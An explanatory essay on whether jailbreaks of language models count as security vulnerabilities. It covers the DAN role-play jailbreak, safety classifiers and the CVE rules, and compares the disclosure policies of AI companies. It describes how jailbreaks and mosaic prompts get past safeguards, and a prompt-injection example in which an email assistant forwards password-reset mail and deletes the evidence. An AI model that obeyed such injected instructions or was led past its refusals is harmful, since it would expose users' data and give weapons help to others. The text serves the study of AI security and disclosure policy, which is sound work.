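# Whether jailbreaks should be treated as security vulnerabilities

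## What is a jailbreak, and what does security mean by a vulnerability?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce output its developer's safeguards were meant to block. Most of the models that people jailbreak are large language models, which generate text in reply to what a user types and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The term comes from owners of early iPhones, who "jailbroke" their phones to install software that Apple did not permit.

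In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to break the product's security. Software makers and independent researchers follow a settled routine in which the finder reports the weakness privately, the maker fixes it, and a public catalogue lists it so that users know to update. AI companies have borrowed parts of this routine for jailbreaks, including paying bounties to people who find them, but people disagree about whether the rest fits.

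### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train the model itself to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) names reinforcement learning from human feedback as the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. People compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If they consistently prefer a polite refusal to bomb-making instructions, the model becomes likely to refuse. Because the model learns this from examples and doesn't check requests against a list of banned topics, the odds of refusal can be different for a request that looks unlike those examples.

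Many developers add a second layer of protection called a safety classifier, a separate AI system that monitors a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built for its own models. The team first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. They used a language model to write examples of both, created more by translating the examples, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and then trained the two classifiers on the results.

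The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$, the probability that the complete answer is harmful given the first $T'$ tokens. Once that estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts that the team had held back from training. With the classifiers in place, the system refused more than 95%. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary users' traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Filters had improved a lot since 2023, when Shen and colleagues tested three external ones. The best of those, OpenAI's moderation tool, lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by only about nine percentage points, though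 on different attacks and a much wider range of topics.

In July 2026, Anthropic said it had set the blocking threshold for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers so that they also block a band of requests it would mostly have preferred to allow, such as requests to find software flaws that other tools can already find. It calls this band the "safety margin". A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but annoys more legitimate users. Because of the margin, someone who gets past the classifier has not necessarily obtained anything dangerous.

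### What a jailbreak does to these safeguards

A jailbreak usually leaves the forbidden request intact and surrounds it with other text. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think tank commentary, gives the example of "Do Anything Now" (DAN), the best known of the early jailbreaks. The user asked ChatGPT to play a character exempt from OpenAI's rules, then put the real question to that character. ChatGPT would often answer in that role a question it had refused when asked directly.

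Shen and colleagues found the first copy of the DAN prompt on Reddit, dated 8 January 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Variants spread to other forums within about a month. The basic version stopped circulating after October 2023, which the researchers tentatively attributed to OpenAI's countermeasures. In all, they collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from the twelve months to December 2023, and most of the people sharing them had posted only one.

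To measure how well such prompts worked, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and checked by hand that the questions were relevant. They asked each question five times with each of 55 prompts, and counted a success only when the model answered the question rather than talking around it. On ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, the average prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time and the most effective one 99.8%. These figures slightly overstate the prompts' effect, because the 13 categories included political lobbying and financial advice, where the models answered many of the questions without a jailbreak. The test is a fairer measure of that effect for questions about illegal activity, which most of the models resisted when asked plainly.

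CNAS classifies DAN as a universal jailbreak because people could attach the same text to almost any request, from hacking to sexual content. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few requests and fails on others. Sharma and colleagues also give DAN as an example of a universal jailbreak, but they only require the technique to work within one domain, such as chemical weapons. Their definition is stricter within that domain, where the technique must reliably defeat the safeguards on the vast majority of questions and produce specific, highly detailed answers.

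One attacker of concern is a person without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. This person cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so the jailbreak has to be reliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the jailbreak has to work on many different questions. General knowledge is of little use in the lab, so the answers have to be detailed. Extracting one paragraph of chemistry helps this person very little, but a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

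Anthropic tested its prototype classifiers against that standard. It invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and offered up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. By a stricter count that required roughly the full detail, nobody got more than six. (The prototype was this robust partly because it refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.) The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the target was all ten questions, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of them would still have exposed a worrying gap. He has a point, since six answers out of ten is not universal but few people would call it narrow, and most real findings fall somewhere between the two.

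### Prompt injection is a different attack

Willison also coined the term "prompt injection", in September 2022, for the attack that people most often confuse with jailbreaking. He named it by analogy with SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input directly into a SQL command, the visitor can type a command of their own, and the database will run it. Applications built on language models similarly join the developer's instructions and outside text into one stream, and the model cannot reliably tell which is which.

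Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, illustrates the danger with an imaginary email assistant. A stranger sends the user a message containing instructions to find any emails about password resets, forward them to the stranger and delete the evidence. The assistant reads the message as part of its ordinary work and follows the instructions. The user has not attacked anything and may never learn what happened.

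By March 2024, people confused the two terms often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, separate the two by target. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on top of one. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. The two attacks also tend to have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's rules to get what they want, whereas in the prompt injections that worry security people most, a third party attacks the user through the model.

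The line between jailbreaking and prompt injection is not perfectly clean. In Willison's own simplest example, the user of a translation app tells it to forget the translation and write like a pirate. No third party is involved, and the user has overridden the operator's instructions. By Willison's test this is still prompt injection, because the app joined the user's text to the operator's. A workable definition therefore has to mention both possible victims: prompt injection places instructions in content that an AI application reads, and the model obeys them against the interests of the user or the operator.

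Many sources merge the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". Willison complained in January 2024 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose that classification for a jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, following a draft international standard on AI terminology. They treat prompt injection as the general mechanism and jailbreaking as the case where the user writes the text to get round a safety rule. Shen and colleagues reverse this relation and list prompt injection among the techniques used in jailbreak prompts. Pillar Security, a vendor in the field, grants that there is some logic in grouping the two, since both work through crafted text, but warns that doing so hides differences that matter when a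 company chooses its defences. Anyone who reads a statistic or a rule about "prompt injection" therefore has to check whether it includes jailbreaks.

### One bug, from discovery to publication

During the test of Anthropic's prototype, one participant at first seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. This was a bug in the everyday sense, a mistake in a particular piece of code, which security professionals know how to handle.

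Suppose, as a typical case, that small firms install a billing program called Quillbook on their own servers, and customers log in to see their invoices. A researcher notices that the web address of her invoice ends in a number. She changes the number and sees somebody else's invoice. The program checks that she is logged in, but the programmers forgot to make it check that the invoice is hers.

Security people would call this a loss of confidentiality, one of three properties they try to protect. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to see information can see it. Integrity means that nobody can alter information or a system without authority; Quillbook would lose it if the researcher could also change the amount due. Availability means that the system works when its users need it; Quillbook would lose it if an attacker could crash the server on the last day of the month. The CVE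 Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". A second clause covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher privately tells Quillbook's maker how to reproduce the problem and agrees to keep it secret for, say, sixty days while the maker prepares a fix. No central authority imposes this practice, and the CVE Program does not require a particular disclosure policy, though it lists an embargo period and an agreed publication date among the common elements of such policies. If the maker stalls, Infosec Institute's *How to reserve a CVE* advises the researcher to turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, an American centre that mediates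 in such cases.

The bug also needs an identifier that everyone can use, which it can get from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Several kinds of organisation, many of them software makers, are authorised to assign CVE identifiers, and the one whose remit best fits the product must get the first opportunity. If Quillbook's maker isn't authorised, the researcher can apply to MITRE, an American nonprofit that acts as an assigner of last resort. On MITRE's form, the researcher enters the type of problem, the vendor, the product, the version, a description and references. A CVE record can be reserved, published or rejected, and board members discuss these states in *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. Quillbook's record stays reserved during the embargo.

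The number of identifiers a discovery gets depends on whether its flaws can be fixed separately. If the researcher finds a similar hole in Quillbook's page for credit notes, and the maker could fix either hole without fixing the other, each gets its own identifier under the rules. Someone, often the maker, also rates each bug from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the firms that run the software use the score to decide what to update first.

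The maker then releases a patch, a change to the product that removes the specific vulnerability. Quillbook's programmers add the missing check and release a new version. The researcher changes the number in the address again and gets an error page, so she knows the fix works. On the agreed day the maker announces the bug, and the catalogue entry should follow within 24 hours and must follow within 72. The entry names the product and the type of weakness, describes the problem, links to at least one public reference and, ideally, states which versions are safe. The rules recommend an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and they set no deadline for the patch. The maker is under pressure to ship one because the researcher has promised to publish.

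### What depends on the label

For Quillbook, the word "vulnerability" determines where the finder sends the report. Someone who finds a jailbreak depends on what each company has chosen to set up. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 in July 2026, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, but excluded some other kinds, such as techniques that reveal the model's standing instructions. CNAS would prefer that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models across the industry.

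The identifier and the 72-hour limit also depend on whether a jailbreak is labelled a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as one. A jailbreak judged to have no such impact gets no entry in the CVE catalogue, so a hospital or bank that has built a service on the affected model cannot look it up there.

Governments may treat a jailbreak report as notice of a defect that the maker should fix or as grounds for withdrawing the product. CNAS describes possible responses ranging from patching the jailbreak, to broader safeguard fixes and identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone, over what the company described as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Quartz (2026) reports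 that when the model returned, Anthropic said the episode had shown that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks.

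## Does a jailbreak fit the definition of a vulnerability?

Suppose a man subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and asks it how to make a toxic chemical, which the developer's usage policy forbids. The model refuses. He asks the same question using a jailbreak, and the model gives him correct, detailed instructions for the synthesis. He has logged in to his own account and typed ordinary text into the chat box.

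The word "jailbreak" tends to merge the exploit and the vulnerability, which security people would first separate. The text he typed is an exploit, a means of attack. The vulnerability, if there is one, is the weakness in the safeguards that let the text work. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site for posts about machine-learning research, similarly treats another fictional scenario as only a new attack on an old vulnerability, because researchers already know that role-play can jailbreak models. Counted that way, the 1,405 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected might exploit only a handful of weaknesses.

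### The synthesis case, clause by clause

The first half of the CVE Program's definition requires an exploitable weakness with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The synthesis case seems to involve an exploitable weakness, because the developer built a safeguard to stop this answer and the safeguard failed.

The impact is harder to find. The subscriber hasn't seen other customers' chats or the company's files. The synthesis he got was general chemistry that the model had learned in training, not a secret entrusted to the product, so confidentiality arguably suffered only in the sense that he lacked permission to see it. Integrity is intact because the model's parameters haven't changed and it will still refuse the same requests from the next customer. The service also kept running.

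The second half of the definition covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The subscriber has violated the developer's explicit policy, so the question is whether that policy is a *security* policy. The CVE rules capitalise terms defined in the programme's glossary, but "security policy" is in lower case and undefined. A separate rule excludes behaviour without a security impact, but it doesn't clarify the term because its examples of an impact include "another violation of security policy".

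The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't give a single answer either. Its glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from government publications. Several describe a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source", and the synthesis case clearly fits that description. Others require a violation of the system's security policy, which raises the same question again. One requires a possible failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which the case doesn't involve. The broadest, "the inability to withstand adversity", seems to cover almost any product.

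Another CVE rule could exclude many jailbreaks even if content policies count. It advises against treating the bypass of "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. A safety classifier seems to be such a technique, since it estimates a probability and blocks whatever passes a threshold. The rule makes exceptions for a specific vulnerability in the implementation and for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". The software error in Anthropic's prototype, which let some flagged text reach the user, would fall under the first exception.

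Oddly, the exception for ineffective techniques means that the worse a developer's safeguard is, the stronger the case for giving its failure a CVE identifier. For example, Anthropic's model refused so few jailbreak attempts without its classifiers that someone could fairly call its refusal training fundamentally ineffective.

Some of the rules favour inclusion. The organisations that assign identifiers may not reject a case solely because it involves AI, and they should assign an identifier if they can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort. They should also normally accept a maker's statement that its product has a vulnerability. A developer that declared jailbreaks of its own products to be vulnerabilities would therefore meet little resistance, though few seem inclined to do so. OpenAI (2025) ties its CVE policy to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Measuring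 the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that vendors seldom accept jailbreak reports.

### The argument from a defeated control

People who want to count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities start from the controls the vendor built. It trained the model to refuse certain requests, perhaps added classifiers, and told the public about both. In a jailbreak, an adversary deliberately defeats those controls, which is roughly what security teams mean by an attack.

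The CVE rules give some weight to a vendor's own claims. Normally it isn't a vulnerability if someone holding a device can break into it. But if the maker says that a phone erases itself after several failed logins, and a thief finds a way to stop the erasure, that counts as a vulnerability because the thief got round a specific defence. This rule covers only physical attacks, but the reasoning applies fairly well to a chatbot whose developer advertises that it won't help with chemical weapons.

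NIST's work on attacks against machine learning also supports this side. In a presentation of its taxonomy, Vassilev lists "misuse" as a goal of attackers and defines it as deliberately getting round technical restrictions that a system's owner has imposed, including those meant to prevent harm to others. The subscriber did that. Including misuse in the taxonomy puts harm to outsiders within the subject of security, although a list of attackers' goals doesn't define a vulnerability.

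Real attackers appear to want jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) relays reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. These accounts are second-hand and don't establish how much the jailbreaks added to what the attackers could already do.

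At least one established security body, the coordinator CERT/CC, has published jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. In April 2025, it issued a numbered vulnerability note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, though it called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own". The Chinese developer DeepSeek disagreed with the label, in effect applying the confidentiality test, which CERT/CC had not done. DeepSeek said no information had leaked because the supposedly confidential system details in the reporter's example were made up by the model. It therefore considered this a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability".

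### The iPhone precedent

Bugs used in phone jailbreaks, which gave AI jailbreaks their name, have received CVE identifiers. On 1 June 2020, for example, Apple released an update that fixed a bug in the kernel, the core of the iPhone's operating system. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13.5.1 and iPadOS 13.5.1* (2020) lists the bug as CVE-2020-9859 and credits its discovery to unc0ver, the team behind a popular jailbreaking tool. According to Duo's *iOS 13.5.1 Fixes Kernel Zero Day*, the team had released a version of the tool that used the bug nine days before the update. Apple had fixed the same bug in 2018, but a later version of the operating system reintroduced it.

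People who ran unc0ver were usually trying to escape Apple's restrictions on their own phones, but Apple still treated the bug unc0ver used as a security vulnerability. This answers one common objection to counting AI jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, that a paying customer can't be an attacker on a product they are entitled to use.

The precedent supports less than it appears to, however, because the identifier belongs to the kernel bug. As Duo explains, the bug allowed an attacker to escape the sandbox, the closed-off area that confines each app, and run any code with the kernel's privileges. A malicious app could have done this on the phone of somebody who had never heard of jailbreaking. The bug therefore meets the first half of the CVE definition whatever one thinks of Apple's rules about software, and Apple would have had to fix it even if it had let owners install anything they liked.

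The comparison holds fully only if the weakness the subscriber used endangers another user of the chatbot. It might if the same model were running an agent that reads strangers' emails, but in the plain synthesis case it endangers no other user.

### The case against inclusion

The first objection to including jailbreaks is that the subscriber's eventual victims, if there are any, are outside the product. Ordinary vulnerabilities can hurt outsiders too, as when criminals hijack thousands of home routers and use them to knock a bank's website offline. But those criminals first have to take control of the routers from their owners, while the subscriber didn't take control of anything.

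NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and denies that the model is defective. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that runs a malicious query as designed, in which case the application is at fault for letting the query through. When a jailbreak works, the model likewise "applies its parameters as trained". NVIDIA also thinks a CVE identifier would help nobody, because it would only restate that models are susceptible to a known kind of attack.

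This argument has two gaps. NVIDIA summarises the CVE definition as a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability and leaves out the half about security policy. The argument also only moves the fault from the model to the application, since NVIDIA itself says that the application failed to detect or limit the hostile input. The subscriber was using an application, with accounts, filters and a price. CVE Board minutes record a similar view from the programme's AI working group, that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. This view supports naming the chatbot instead of the model in a CVE entry, but it doesn't justify leaving the entry out.

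A stronger objection is that nobody can say exactly what the broken rule requires. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes this difficulty precise, starting from a set $P$ of permitted texts. A filter on a model's inputs or outputs passes any text in $P$ unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

A programmer can write $P$ for Quillbook, the billing program in the earlier example, in one line: the invoice must belong to the logged-in customer. A chatbot's $P$ usually depends on meaning, as in "no instructions for illegal activities". Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no output filter can reliably enforce such a rule.

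They also show that a user can get forbidden material without receiving a forbidden answer. In what they call a mosaic prompt, the user splits the task into harmless-looking parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and then puts them together. One of their examples is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Much of it consists of individually benign functions, and a filter that checks one request at a time cannot detect what the user will build.

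Every answer in a mosaic attack belongs to $P$, so if the policy applies to single answers, the user has broken no rule and there is nothing to report. If the policy applies to what the user assembles from those answers, the user has broken it, but no single response was wrong, whereas a Quillbook tester can point to the page that displayed somebody else's invoice.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that mosaic prompts are seriously limited because the attacker has to know the structure $S$ or learn it from the model. In their extreme example, a model supplies only letters of the alphabet, and anyone able to arrange them into a forbidden text must already know the text. The attacker that worries Anthropic, a person without scientific training, may not know which harmless questions to ask. An ordinary jailbreak can give that person help that splitting the task often can't, and the developer's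 rule against providing a complete synthesis is clear enough to tell when a jailbreak has broken it.

Glukhov and colleagues ask in their paper's title whether this is a machine-learning challenge or a computer security problem, and they answer that it is a security problem. Neither side should read too much into that phrase. The researchers mean that developers should stop hoping for a perfect filter and borrow methods, such as access controls and user monitoring, that security teams use against problems they can't fully solve. They don't propose counting each successful jailbreak as a vulnerability.

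The last objection is that the information may be available elsewhere. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model can rarely tell whether a request is dangerous, because the danger depends on context the model can't see. For example, a phishing email is malicious because of the web page it links to. They add that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. They recommend placing most defences outside the model and measuring marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

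Narayanan and Kapoor call jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and say that they are discussing misuse that requires no jailbreak, although people sometimes cite this essay as if it dismissed jailbreaks. They also make an exception for content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children. In reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) accepts many of their points but maintains that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model itself. The biological example is also dated, since models are far more capable than they were in March 2024, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think jailbroken ones may already be able to help with chemical or biological weapons.

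In any case, availability elsewhere doesn't affect whether a jailbreak fits the definition. If a Quillbook customer had already posted his invoice online, the missing check would still be a vulnerability, just a less serious one in his case. Likewise, if a jailbreak produces a synthesis that anyone can find in a library, that is a good reason to give it a low score, but not to deny that it is a vulnerability.

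### If bypasses never end, is each one a bug?

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), the security researcher Michael Bargury argues that blocking a specific prompt protects almost nobody, because another one will turn up, often on the same day, and that calling the problem "fixed" gives users false comfort. He would treat prompt injections like malware. Defenders share a new virus's digital fingerprint as widely and quickly as they can, rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He still wants researchers to disclose mistakes in how a company has built an agent.

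Bargury is writing there about prompt injection, but he gives a more general reason in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* (July 2025). He distinguishes hard boundaries, which software enforces, from soft boundaries, which depend on a model's learned behavior. An attacker needs a software bug to cross a hard boundary. He argues that soft boundaries work most of the time but will always have counterexamples, so a bypass "isn’t a bug–it’s the system working as intended". Refusal training is a soft boundary in this sense. Security people call the resulting attitude "assume breach", which means designing a system with the expectation that attackers will get in. Microsoft (2024) similarly advises assuming that any generative model could be susceptible to jailbreaks and limiting the damage that would follow.

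There is good evidence that bypasses are plentiful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. It would be absurd to give each of these jailbreaks its own CVE identifier.

Jailbreaks can still be worth reporting. Microsoft's advice includes detecting them and responding to them. Xander Davies, who worked on safeguards at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), says in *Safeguards in 2025+* that preventing jailbreaks forever will probably be too hard. He thinks it more practical to notice when someone has found one and respond quickly, for instance by training the model against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks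 from a few examples. Someone has to receive the reports, discard duplicates and decide which are urgent, and this costs money. The UK's cyber and AI security agencies warned about the cost but broadly welcomed reporting programmes, in a post described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

The comparison with malware also works less well for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. Defenders everywhere can use a virus's fingerprint to block it, and the fingerprint doesn't let anyone rebuild the virus. When a jailbreak works on a hosted chatbot, the developer is the main party who can block it, and publishing the text gives every other user a working copy. Bargury argues persuasively that a single bypass shouldn't count as a single bug, but his case for immediate publication doesn't apply to a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions.

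### What each side has to assume about "security policy"

Some security policies include rules about content. Many companies, for example, run software that stops employees from emailing out customers' card numbers, and people accept this as security because it protects data that the company holds. The disagreement is over whether security also covers rules that protect people outside the product from what an authorised user learns.

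People who count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities have to assume that a restriction becomes security policy once a vendor uses technical means to enforce it against people trying to get around it, no matter whom the restriction protects. They also have to explain why safety classifiers aren't the kind of imperfect detection that the CVE rules normally exclude. OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited political lobbying and financial advice, so by that standard a user who persuaded a model to recommend a pension fund after it had refused would have exploited a vulnerability. They can avoid this result by counting only rules against serious harm, but then they need an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is before deciding whether it is a vulnerability.

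People who would exclude jailbreaks must assume that security policy protects only the product, its owner and its users. This assumption is closer to how the CVE catalogue has traditionally worked, but under it a bug that exposes one Quillbook invoice is a vulnerability, while a weakness that gives any subscriber reliable instructions for a chemical weapon is not.

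## How do security frameworks and AI companies classify jailbreaks?

People can read the official definitions of a vulnerability to include or exclude jailbreaks, so in practice security bodies and AI companies decide how to treat them. Security bodies publish frameworks, which are reference lists of attacks and weaknesses, and these mostly include jailbreaks. AI companies write the rules on which reports their security teams will accept, and their vulnerability programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks and direct the reports elsewhere.

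### What the frameworks list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications, publishes a similar Top 10 for applications built on large language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and treats jailbreaking as a form of it in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety rules entirely. Willison objects to merging the two. Because OWASP does so, its ranking doesn't show how much of the top risk comes from jailbreaks.

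According to OWASP, application developers can reduce prompt injection through their instructions to the model and their handling of input, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Many firms that use OWASP's list build on someone else's model and can't make those updates themselves.

MITRE, the last-resort assigner of CVE identifiers, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. ATLAS gives jailbreaking its own entry, although it describes a jailbreak as a carefully crafted prompt injection. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, an older catalogue that lists phishing as a way into a company's network, even though nobody requests a CVE identifier when an employee clicks on a phishing link. The ATLAS entry is good evidence that defenders should plan for jailbreaks, but it doesn't settle whether a jailbreakable model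 has a vulnerability.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2) comes closer to Willison's distinction. It places jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's ordinary user, and separates them from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside content. It also lists misuse, the subscriber's goal in the synthesis case, separately from attacks on availability, integrity and privacy.

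The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), another MITRE list, matters more for bug reports because CVE entries use it to name the type of weakness. For Quillbook, the type would be a missing authorisation check. The nearest entry for jailbreaks, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts from outside text so that the model can't tell a user's words from the developer's instructions. That describes Willison's email assistant well. It also describes a shop's chatbot that a customer talks into discussing politics when the developer told it to discuss only shoes. But a model's refusal to explain chemical weapons comes largely from training, so there may be no developer's instruction for it to confuse with the user's words. A CVE entry for the synthesis case would probably have to cite a much more general weakness.

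The CVE Program has no separate category for jailbreaks, so its general rules apply. Under those rules, the company that made the product often gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE ID. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", with jailbreaks as the first example. OpenAI still calls them vulnerabilities, which suggests that the disagreement is more about which team has to handle the report than about the word.

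### Microsoft's two tracks

Piao and colleagues observe that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Microsoft has published unusually detailed rules for handling them. Microsoft (2023) extended its "bug bar", the scale it uses to rate reported vulnerabilities, to AI systems so that outside researchers and its own engineers would share a framework for discussing reports.

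The current version has two families of security vulnerability. One is "inferential information disclosure", which means working out something secret by querying a model. Its severity depends on how confidential the information is. For example, reconstructing confidential records from the training data is "Important", while reconstructing public ones is "Low".

Prompt injection belongs to the other family, "inference manipulation", which covers attacks that change a model's responses without changing the model. Microsoft rates a prompt injection "Critical" if it lets the attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to "Important". Both ratings require harm to a user other than the attacker. Microsoft doesn't count getting a service to reveal its system prompt,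 the standing instructions from its developer, as a vulnerability.

Microsoft handles reports of harmful content separately. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, and gives it no severity rating. It considers the depth of the model's answer, how available the information is elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is in scope only if it includes information that isn't readily available to the public. Another category, "malicious uses", covers content that greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources that a harmful activity requires.

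Under these rules, the synthesis case would probably be out of scope if the recipe is in any good chemistry library. If it isn't, Microsoft might investigate, but the report would have no urgency rating. The content categories also include profanity, so a jailbreak that makes Copilot swear and one that makes it explain a nerve agent could both be classified only as "in scope". This seems to be a weakness of the content track, given how much work Microsoft put into grading the security track.

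To use the content track, a researcher files a report through the same online portal as for an ordinary security bug and selects "AI derived harm" under "Security Impact". Child sexual abuse material is an exception and must be reported through the tools inside each product. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, whose rules the company last revised in October 2026, normally gives no awards for these content issues. It also excludes prompt injection that has no "security impact on users other than the attacker".

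Under the same rules, researchers should report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Someone who jailbreaks Copilot and concludes that the underlying OpenAI model is at fault might reasonably report it to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public programmes don't accept jailbreaks.

### What the other companies accept

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The programme excludes jailbreaks, but it covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's AI agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of proprietary information about the model's reasoning and ways to get around account restrictions.

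The announcement's scope is not entirely clear. It excludes jailbreaks in general, then excludes bypasses of content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as those that produce rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. A researcher whose jailbreak produces weapons instructions could infer from the second exclusion that the jailbreak is in scope.

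OpenAI handles some of the most dangerous jailbreaks through a private programme. The programme began as a test of GPT-5.5 and now continues for GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. It covers universal jailbreaks in biology, and participants have to defeat a biosafety challenge that the company has set in advance. It does not cover jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking or to answer a single alarming question about chemistry.

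Google started a dedicated reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", a term for models behaving in ways their developers didn't intend. It covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, copy the model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. Presumably a prompt injection that does one of these things would still qualify because of its result.

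An earlier Google programme excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of a harmful question whose answer is already online. Microsoft and OpenAI have similar tests, so all three companies have at some point used a version of the marginal risk that the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring. The companies use it to decide whether to consider a report, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to assess how dangerous a model is.

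Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only from researchers admitted to its bounty programme, but anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a newer channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave count OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Microsoft arguably belongs on that list too, at least for Copilot, because of its content track.

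Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both exclude jailbreaks and content issues from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI directs "model issues" to a separate safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

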